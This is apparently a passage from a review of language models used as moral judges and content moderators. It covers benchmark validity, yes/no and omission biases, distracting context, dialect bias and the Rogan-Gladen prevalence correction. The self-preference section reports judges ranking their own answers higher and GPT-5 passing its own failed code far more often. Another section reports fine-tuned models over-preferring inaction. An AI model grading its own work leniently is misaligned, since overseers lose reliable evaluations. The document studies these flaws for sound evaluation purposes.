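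The team's 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is more modestly titled *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) still group Delphi with ETHICS as work that reduces moral judgement to labelling short scenarios, which lets models rely on surface cues. They cite critics who call this a category error because it flattens differences in values and ignores how people revise a verdict when they learn more. LaCroix and Luccioni, who deny that moral benchmarks have a ground truth, suggest in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that researchers should talk about values instead of ethics, since a value always belongs to somebody. Researchers who followed that advice would describe Delphi's score as agreement with its crowd workers.

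### Correlation is not agreement

A score can mislead even as a measure of agreement with people. Many studies ask people and a model to rate how wrong various acts are, then report the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Suppose forum members rate five comments from 0 (fine) to 10 (terrible), and the forum removes any comment rated 5 or higher. Judge A rates every comment two points higher than the members do, while Judge B is usually off by one point in either direction.

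| | Members | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Comment 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Comment 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Comment 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Comment 5 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Correlation with members | | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Average error | | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Comments removed | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Judge A has a perfect correlation but removes twice as many comments as the members would. Judge B has a lower correlation and removes exactly the right ones. The reason is clear from a standard formula for the average squared difference between a judge's ratings and people's:

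D = (m_J − m_H)² + (s_J − s_H)² + 2 s_J s_H (1 − r)

Here m is the average rating, s is the standard deviation, r is the correlation, and J and H stand for the judge and the humans. The first term measures whether the judge is harsher or more lenient overall than the humans, and the second whether it spreads its ratings more widely or narrowly than they do. Correlation affects only the last term. For Judge A, the whole difference of 4 comes from the first term, so the correlation doesn't reflect it.

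Grizzard and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of ChatGPT in *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*. According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Grizzard and colleagues report stable and substantial biases even where the model's ratings correlate highly with people's. An operator who knows about a constant bias can correct it fairly easily, for example by subtracting two points from each of Judge A's ratings. But an operator who sees only the correlation won't know that a correction is needed.

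Comparing averages alone is no better, since a judge that gave every comment a 4 would match the members' average exactly. A useful report gives the average difference, the spread, the correlation and how often the final decisions match.

### Scoring the reasoning

Some dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, so comparing verdicts may not be a fair test. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, weighted from −3 to +3, such as whether the response considers a particular person's interests or avoids recommending something illegal.

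The researchers then scored the written reasoning that models produce before their final answers. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48% of those about logical reasoning, which include weighing one consideration against another. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical reasoning, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9%.) Commercial providers usually show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a point missing from the summary may have been in the full version.

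A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons badly. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, and the researchers suspect this is because small models write out more of their steps. They also had experts write high-quality analyses of about 500 words on each of 30 dilemmas, with one group arguing for one conclusion and a second group for the other. The two groups' analyses averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similar scores suggest that the rubrics don't favour one conclusion, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a small preference. The scores also show that an expert can reason well in 500 words and still miss much of what another expert put in the rubric.

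Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underestimates models because it gave models and philosophers different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might consider, while the models just discussed the case. In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, then measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered, taking the criteria's weights into account.

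| Model | Coverage by the model's rubric | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

The large gap between the columns suggests that models can identify many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. But Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, covered more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either even small models can identify most of what matters in these dilemmas, as Zhu and Lazar conclude, or the coverage test is too easy.

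### How good is the scorer?

The choice between these explanations depends on GPT-oss-120b, the language model that did the scoring in both studies. *MoReBench* validated this scorer on 100 dilemmas. Two experts independently decided whether models' responses met each criterion, with good agreement (kappa 0.75). For each of 7,176 decisions, the researchers picked one expert's label at random as the reference. The paper reports a macro F1 of 76.3% for the scorer, which is the lowest of five scores calculated separately for responses from each of three models and for each of two types of dilemma.

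If two raters say "yes" equally often, their macro F1 is (1 + κ)/2. On that assumption, the scorer's 76.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53, well below the experts' 0.75. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because 76.3% is the worst of the five results. GPT-5 did only slightly better, at 77.5%, and cost about 80 times as much.

Zhu and Lazar asked the scorer a new question, whether a philosopher's criterion makes the same point as anything on the model's list. They report no human check of its answers. They found high coverage for every model, including small ones, but a scorer that accepts loose matches would produce the same result. One could test for this by comparing each model's list with the philosophers' rubric for an unrelated dilemma. If coverage stayed high, the scorer would be too lenient. In a cruder comparison based on similarity of wording, only 53.5% of the philosophers'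 points had a close match. That method misses points that are phrased differently, so the real coverage probably lies between the two estimates.

The models also listed many points that the philosophers had not. In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 of these for every point that only the philosophers made. Length explains some of this. GPT-5.4, which had the highest ratio, wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, while the philosophers wrote about 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had a ratio of 1.63, even though it wrote about as many criteria as the philosophers. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. That is sensible advice for any essay, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that such points may not count as moral considerations.

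### Whose rubric is at fault?

Zhu and Lazar's second criticism is that many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet, not ones tied to a single line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and found that 44% broke this rule. For instance, one required a response to explain that refusing medication leaves "your therapist with an unclear path forward", which a good answer could easily omit.

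That 44% comes from the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar compared. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, all three agreed that only 23.8% of the philosophers' criteria broke the rule, compared with 5.8% of the criteria written by models. The philosophers therefore did follow the rule less closely, if the three models are right about what it requires. But the three models may just prefer the general phrasing that models tend to use, and no human checked this either.

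After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the problematic criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. This could mean that the original wording had hidden good reasoning, or that the new criteria are so broad that almost any competent answer meets them. A response now meets the criterion about the therapist if it addresses the "practical implications of declining medication". Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0% on the new version, barely below GPT-5.4's 89.9%, so the test is unlikely to measure the harder parts of moral reasoning.

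Zhu and Lazar show that *MoReBench* scores are poor evidence that models overlook what matters. They have less evidence that models weigh considerations well, because a model can include "weighs loyalty against honesty" in a list without weighing the two. They accept that judging whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning requires a different kind of test. They also say that the analysis task lacks a human comparison, although the experts' 500-word analyses come close to one. Asking philosophers and models to analyse the same dilemmas at the same length, with graders who don't know who wrote what, would be more informative than another round of scoring by models.

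*MoReBench* also has 150 dilemmas that test whether models can reason within a given moral theory. Models averaged 66% on Kantian ethics and 65% on utilitarianism, but 58% on virtue ethics and 57% on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. However, each theory had its own rubrics, so the differences may partly reflect how demanding the experts made them.

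### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Haas and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. As Zhu and Lazar summarize it, current evaluations show at most moral *performance*, meaning acceptable answers, and not the *competence* that would justify trusting a model's moral reasoning. A judge might condemn the remark about idiots because it recognizes contempt for another person, or because its training data contained condemnations of similar sentences. The verdict is the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

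Zhu and Lazar agree that the relation between performance and competence raises deep questions, but think researchers have overstated the evidence that models perform badly. An operator whose cases closely resemble the test cases may need only good performance. The distinction matters more for unfamiliar cases, where a judge that relies on resemblance to familiar ones may fail without warning. One way to look for competence is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the verdict changes appropriately.

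Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how context affects the moral judgments of 22 models. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers changed dilemmas like this by spelling out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that followed rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

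In a survey of 132 people, verdicts shifted in the same direction as the models' did. People responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to the stated benefits (8 points), while most models responded most to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas didn't predict whether its verdicts would shift on the same dilemmas as theirs. This last result is tentative because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and most of those in the paper's main comparison are smaller.

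It is also unclear how much a good judge's verdicts should shift with context. Some philosophers think people may do more for their families than for strangers, and others think morality should be impartial. A vivid description of screaming adds little to the fact that people are suffering. The experiment shows how models and people respond to context, but someone still has to decide which responses are justified.

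### Agreeing on blame but not on what follows

A judge can also agree with people about one moral question and disagree about another. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, on a case in which two patients need the same kidney. One patient has a history of behaviour, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. On a five-point scale, the models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people in an earlier study rated it at 4.42.

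Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random and said it would be unfair to decide by past behaviour. If the patient had no way of knowing the risks, the models also reduced the responsibility they assigned to the patient more than people did. Extended reasoning brought most model families closer to people on responsibility, but if anything moved them further away on who should get the kidney.

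The models' answer isn't obviously a mistake, since one can reasonably hold that patients shouldn't lose treatment because of blame. But an operator who tested only the question about responsibility would have concluded that the models judge much as people do. Similarly, a judge on a forum might agree with the moderators about which comments are wrong but not about which ones deserve a ban, so the forum should test it on the exact decision it will make.

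### More consistent but no better

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether rewarding good arguments would improve the moral verdicts of Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google. They extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to confirm that no action in any of them could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it chose.

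The model was a reasonable judge of arguments. On pairs written by people, it picked the one that human raters preferred 78.5% of the time, leaving out pairs on which it called a tie or changed its answer with the order. Training nevertheless had mixed effects on its moral judgement:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
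| Model sides with whoever tells the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts a questionable framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent, but it took the storyteller's side almost as often as before and did slightly worse on fables. It also used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons with "because", so it sounded more certain without being right more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict accepts the premises in the question because that is the easiest way to reach one. This explanation is plausible but untested.

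These results come from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. However, two variants of the training had similar effects, and so did a method without any training. Putting four chosen examples in the prompt cut the changes caused by order to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases. Accepting the user's framing would be a serious fault on a forum, because the member who reports a comment usually describes it in the worst light.

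The gain in consistency didn't extend to the model's other task, comparing arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments on 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

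## Systematic bias in judges' verdicts

A judge that sides with whoever reports a comment repeats the same kind of mistake, so averaging more of its verdicts will not remove it. Researchers call such a pattern "bias", but they use the word in two senses.

### Leans and irrelevant influences

In one sense, a judge is biased if, compared with reference labels, it errs more often in one direction or about one group. The forum's judge flagged 78 comments when the moderators had labelled only 50 as insults, so it is biased towards flagging. ChatGPT had the opposite bias when it checked biographies, because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts.

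In the other sense, a judge is biased if its verdict changes with something that should not matter, such as the order of two answers. Order affected the verdicts of several of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

Researchers can measure an irrelevant influence on a judge's verdicts without knowing which verdicts are correct. Suppose the forum shows its judge every comment twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The correct verdict is the same both times, so if the judge flags only one version, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. If this happens with 20% of the comments, at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. The forum should also repeat some comments with the same name, because a judge with poor repeatability will sometimes change its verdict even when nothing in the comment has changed. If the verdicts that differ between the two names mostly go one way, for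 example against women, the name is biasing them.

A judge that never flags anything would pass this test and still be useless. Somebody also has to decide what is irrelevant, which can itself be a moral question.

Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had four models judge from the text alone whether news articles were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of calling real stories fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news, with the same claims, changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently, so style was probably not the main cause. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since claims about a celebrity's private life are hard to check without looking anything up. But telling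 DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was an entertainment-news fact-checker halved its false alarms, with no detectable loss in the fake stories it caught, so many of those false alarms were avoidable. The same instruction barely helped GPT-5.2.

### What a yes-or-no answer mixes together

Suppose a forum asks its model judge "Do you approve of removing this comment?" and, in a separate conversation, "Do you oppose removing this comment?" A consistent judge answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so over many pairs it answers "yes" half the time. Language models often answer "no" to both. This could be a bias towards the word "no", towards the option printed last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes, and a single "no" isn't enough to tell which.

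*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences using 20 established moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying. Each dilemma offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested. The experiment included 1.35 million trials. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about animals, so the main results cover the other 18.

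The method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's stance without a yes-or-no question. The model rates how acceptable each course of action is, on several scales and in several wordings. Its stance, θ, is the average rating for breaking the rule minus the average rating for following it, and runs from −1 to +1.
2. Reverse the question. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses to break the rule when "yes" means breaking it, and p₋ the probability when "no" means breaking it. The apparent bias is p₊ − p₋, and p₊ + p₋ − 1 gives a second estimate of the stance. A model that always answers "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its apparent bias is −1 and its estimated stance is 0.
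3. Reverse the order of the options. When "yes" comes first, the apparent bias is the pull of the word plus the pull of the position. When "no" comes first, it is the pull of the word minus the pull of the position. Half the sum of the two results is therefore the word effect, and half the difference is the position effect.
4. Replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and vary the question, the order and the meaning of each label independently. The remaining tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes is what Huang calls verdict attachment.

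Two of the models, both with reasoning off, gave very different results. Positive numbers mean a bias towards answering "yes", choosing the option printed first, or affirming.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias, "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word effect | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position effect | −0.21 | about −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment, labels A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

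Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias of any configuration. A score of −0.91 means that it answered "yes" to only (1 − 0.91) / 2, or about 4.5%, of the questions, when a consistent model would have answered "yes" to half. The word "no" and the last position both attracted it, and the two effects add up to the whole −0.91. With "no" printed first they work against each other, which leaves −0.70 + 0.21, or −0.49. With neutral labels the model had no clear tendency to affirm or reject, so its many "no" answers are not evidence of moral caution. (Huang could not use all of this model's answers, so the exact figures are less certain than the pattern.)

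With the labels A and B, GPT-5.6-Luna affirmed what the question proposed about 71% of the time, or (1 + 0.42) / 2. The same tendency appeared with four other sets of labels and at every level of reasoning, with values between +0.16 and +0.42. A test that only reverses the question would miss this bias, because it gives a value of −0.08, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Huang correctly concludes that an audit with reversed yes-or-no questions will pass some models whose largest bias it can't detect, but this doesn't mean that Luna's yes-or-no answers are badly skewed. In that format, affirming always means saying "yes", so the word effect of −0.03 already includes any bias toward affirming. Luna's bias toward affirming either is cancelled by a bias against the word "yes" or appears only with other labels. It therefore has little average effect on answers to plain yes-or-no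 questions, but an operator who switches to A and B to avoid word effects may bring it out.

Every configuration had at least one statistically significant effect. Huang estimated about a dozen effects per configuration without correcting for the number of tests, so some would be significant by chance, but the large effects are much too big to be explained this way. The large effects also don't shrink steadily in newer models. Claude Opus 5 had only small effects at maximum reasoning, but with reasoning off, the word, the position and the label all influenced its verdicts.

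Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6 it nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. Luna's apparent bias stayed the same, while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls at the low setting, so operators should check that the model actually reasons.

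The size of the bias depends on the questions too. Huang models the two probabilities as

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where m is the model's susceptibility to the wording and s is how gradually its answers shift as its stance changes. Take a model with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma where it has no preference (θ = 0), p₊ is 82% and p₋ is 18%, a gap of 64 points. On one where it strongly favours breaking the rule (θ = 0.9), the gap is less than 5 points. A test made up of easy cases will therefore make almost any judge look unbiased. Gemini 3 Flash had a small apparent bias partly because it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, whereas GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 and still showed little bias.

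Huang also tested a way to avoid the problem. The model writes its decision in its own words, with no options to choose from, and a second model records which course it chose. Two transcribing models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies and disagreed only about whether the rest contained a clear decision. Both found one in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. The recorded decisions correlated closely with the ratings from the first step (median 0.87), although a correlation can't rule out a constant bias. The forum could do the same by having its judge write a short assessment of each comment and a second model extract the verdict.

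### Preferring to do nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found this bias to be stronger in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 than in people. Their first experiment compared the models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

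404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in problems about the common good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. In everyday dilemmas from Reddit, switching between "yes" and "no" versions of a question changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

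The training that turns a model into a chatbot may be partly responsible. In a final experiment, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, but neither the version without that training nor a version trained on data from psychology experiments did. This is good evidence about Llama, but the experiment tested no other model family.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, OMIT, with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely.

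| | The friend is waiting for instructions | The friend is about to kill the deer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will you have your friend kill it? | Will you stop your friend? |
| Result of "yes" | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| Result of "no" | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

Answering "no" twice counts as omission bias, because the model chooses inaction both times even though the outcomes are opposite. Answering "yes" twice counts as action bias.

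Among eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 49% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent, as Gemini 2.0 Flash was when it answered "yes" twice in 23% of the pairs. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average but increased action bias. Asking them to argue against their first answer increased omission bias.

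These rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. The models averaged about 30% on these dilemmas, but about 17% on a random sample of all valid scenarios.

OMIT also has a flaw that Huang's method makes easy to see. Inaction always goes with the word "no", so a model that favours that word gets a high score for omission bias. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would make "yes" the answer for inaction, which would help distinguish omission bias from a preference for "no". Until someone runs that version, the scores show that a model is inconsistent but not why.

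The difference between acting and not acting may also matter morally. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a person who agrees might refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. But whether the answer is worded as "yes" or "no" doesn't matter under any moral theory.

### Unrelated details

Small changes in presentation can alter moral verdicts. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The models' answers shifted so much that Oh and Demberg rejected earlier conclusions about how closely models agree with people.

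In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant short stories and images before moral questions and measured how the probabilities of the models' answers changed. They collected 30 stories and 30 images, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, such as a description of a bad smell. Most of the models were small (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B), but they also tested GPT-4.1 with the stories only.

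In ambiguous dilemmas, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Even in clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral option by about 30 points. Compared with neutral stories, however, unpleasant ones lowered this probability by at most 9 points in any model, so much of Llama's drop came from having any story in the prompt, not from its emotional tone. Tone mattered far more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. Its probability of answering "wrong" was 53 points higher after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones.

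The effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. A forum that uses a small model should therefore leave unrelated material out of the prompt, such as the rest of a heated thread, unless the rule requires it.

Larger and newer models seem to resist such influences better. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotions to moral claims shifted most models' ratings but hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), a broader test of 45 models, found that they followed the pattern of a known cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of decisions. Larger models did so up to 39.5% less often, and more specific prompts reduced the rate by up to 14.9%.

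### Dialect, language and politics

A judge that perfectly reproduces biased reference labels will have perfect accuracy and the same bias, so the bias is hard to detect by comparing the judge with those labels. Sap, Card and colleagues found this kind of bias in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African-American English or written by people who identified as African American. The classifiers had learned this from human labels. Annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect.

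One way to test for bias is to compare texts that mean the same thing in different dialects, as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri et al., 2024) did. Language models, including GPT-4, matched speakers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had not removed the effect. Work by Hartmann and colleagues on Perspective showed that the problem also persists in widely used tools.

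Explicit descriptions of people can also change verdicts. Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes, the characteristics that discrimination law covers, in four ethical dilemmas. All nine models they tested showed significant biases over 50,400 trials, but not all in the same direction. Open models tended to favour marginalized groups more strongly than closed ones did.

Models' moral preferences can also vary with the language of the prompt, as *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found using the Moral Machine Experiment's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked whether such differences reflect conditions in the countries where each language is spoken. For instance, bribing an official may seem more excusable where the state barely functions. The study had six recent models rate the acceptability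 of various acts in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali.

Ratings varied more between languages for questions that left the institutions involved implicit than for private matters such as deceiving a friend, but not for questions that named the institutions. However, Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, between implicit and explicit questions, was not statistically significant. The differences were also small, with a standard deviation between languages of at most 0.34 on a 1-to-5 scale for any implicit question. If the prompt doesn't give the country, a judge might reasonably infer it from the language and take its institutions into account. The language should make no difference once the prompt gives the country, so an operator can test for this bias by translating the same complete description.

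There is less direct evidence about political lean. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) told models to act as jurors with different political views. Compared with neutral jurors, conservative jurors judged defendants more severely and liberal jurors judged them more leniently. This shows that models respond to an assigned ideology, but it doesn't show which way they lean without one. Measuring that requires rating how political a text is, which models do only moderately well. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average ratings of three model judges and three people had a correlation of 0.63 across 100 texts. The forum could test its own judge more simply by swapping the parties' names in a set of comments and comparing the verdicts.

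### Favouring one's own text

Judges often evaluate text that they or closely related models wrote. On the forum, this would happen if members drafted comments with the model that moderates them. A judge may rank its own answers first because they are the best, so researchers have to separate favouritism from quality.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how much models favour their own answers by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is 1. The average bias was 1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured their own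 answers. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by 0.09. For simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62.

This is strong evidence that models rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but it doesn't prove favouritism. If a model's standard for a good answer includes thoroughness, it will write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly, whoever wrote them. Without independent labels, one can't tell whether the model that wrote the answer or the other seven judges had the better standard.

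*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. On a set of simpler instructions, the preference was statistically significant for only two of 12 judges. Results on medical rubrics were mixed, and four judges were harsher on their own answers than on those from unrelated models. The medical results probably understate the bias, because the reference verdicts came from a vote among models from the same families as the judges.

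The figure of 20 also has an explanation other than favouritism. The misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write a bug may also stop it from noticing the bug. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation more directly. It takes questions that a judge got wrong and replaces the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge prefers the replacement to the right answer as often as it preferred its own, the cause is confusion rather than self-preference. On general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answer with an average probability of 39%, only 7 percentage points higher than for other models' worse answers.

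Across all their tests, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this check. They tested older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4, and some larger models still clearly preferred their own answers. Nobody seems to have applied the same check to the models that Ansari and colleagues tested, so it is unclear how much of those models' bias is favouritism.

Judges can also favour answers from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare each other's answers, with no model judging its own. A simple comparison made Qwen look very biased and Yi not at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The researchers then compared how different judges treated the same family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from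 the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 points from a related judge, and the average gain across all four families was 6.7 points. Judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, and allowing for this cut the estimated effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains much of it.

A panel of judges from different model families reduces self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains. The safest judge for the forum would be one from a family that few members use for writing.

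### When the human is the biased one

A judge that differs from people may be correcting a human mistake. If the law makes sympathy irrelevant, for example, the human judges who favoured sympathetic war-crimes defendants were biased, and the models that ignored sympathy were right. But *Judge AI* reports that GPT showed no significant sympathy effect even when the researchers told it to take sympathy into account. A judge that can't follow such an instruction is applying the only approach it has rather than correcting a bias, and that inflexibility would be a fault wherever the rules allow mercy.

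Testing people and models with the same irrelevant changes can often show which of them is biased, even when the correct verdict is unknown. Sympathy changed the human verdicts but not the models'. Reversing yes-or-no questions changed the models' answers much more than people's.

This method doesn't help when both sides are consistent and still disagree. People and models disagreed like this about whether a history of heavy drinking should count against a kidney patient, and only an argument about fairness can settle who is right. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared 52 models with people on the Moral Machine dilemmas and found that updating a model did not always bring its choices closer to people's.

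Removing a bias doesn't guarantee good verdicts, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A moderator that tossed a coin for every comment would have no omission bias, emotional influence or political lean, but it would remove about half of the harmless comments.

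## Drawing conclusions from a judge that errs

A judge with known faults can still be useful, depending on what someone wants to conclude from its verdicts. The forum might want to estimate what share of its comments are insults, rank its discussion boards by number of insults, or decide whether to remove a particular comment.

| Use | What the forum needs | What ruins the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
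| Estimating a share | Error rates that it has measured and that still hold | Error rates that have changed |
| Ranking | Roughly the same error rates on every board | Error rates that differ between boards |
| Deciding one case | A correct verdict on this comment | Any mistake on this comment |

About half of the comments that the forum's active judge flags are harmless, so its flags are a poor basis for automatic deletion. But the forum knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, so it can still use the flags to estimate the share of insults fairly well. The judge will also correctly rank the boards by their share of insults if its error rates are the same on all of them.

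### Estimating how common something is

Let π be the true share of insults, f the share of comments the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged comments consist of the insults it catches and the harmless comments it flags by mistake:

f = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a judge flags 20% of comments, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true share of insults is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 12.5%. As a check, 10,000 comments would then include 1,250 insults. The judge would flag 1,125 of the insults and 875 of the 8,750 harmless comments, for a total of 2,000 flags, or 20%. The forum can use the correction to recover the true number of insults, but not to find out which 875 flags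 are wrong.

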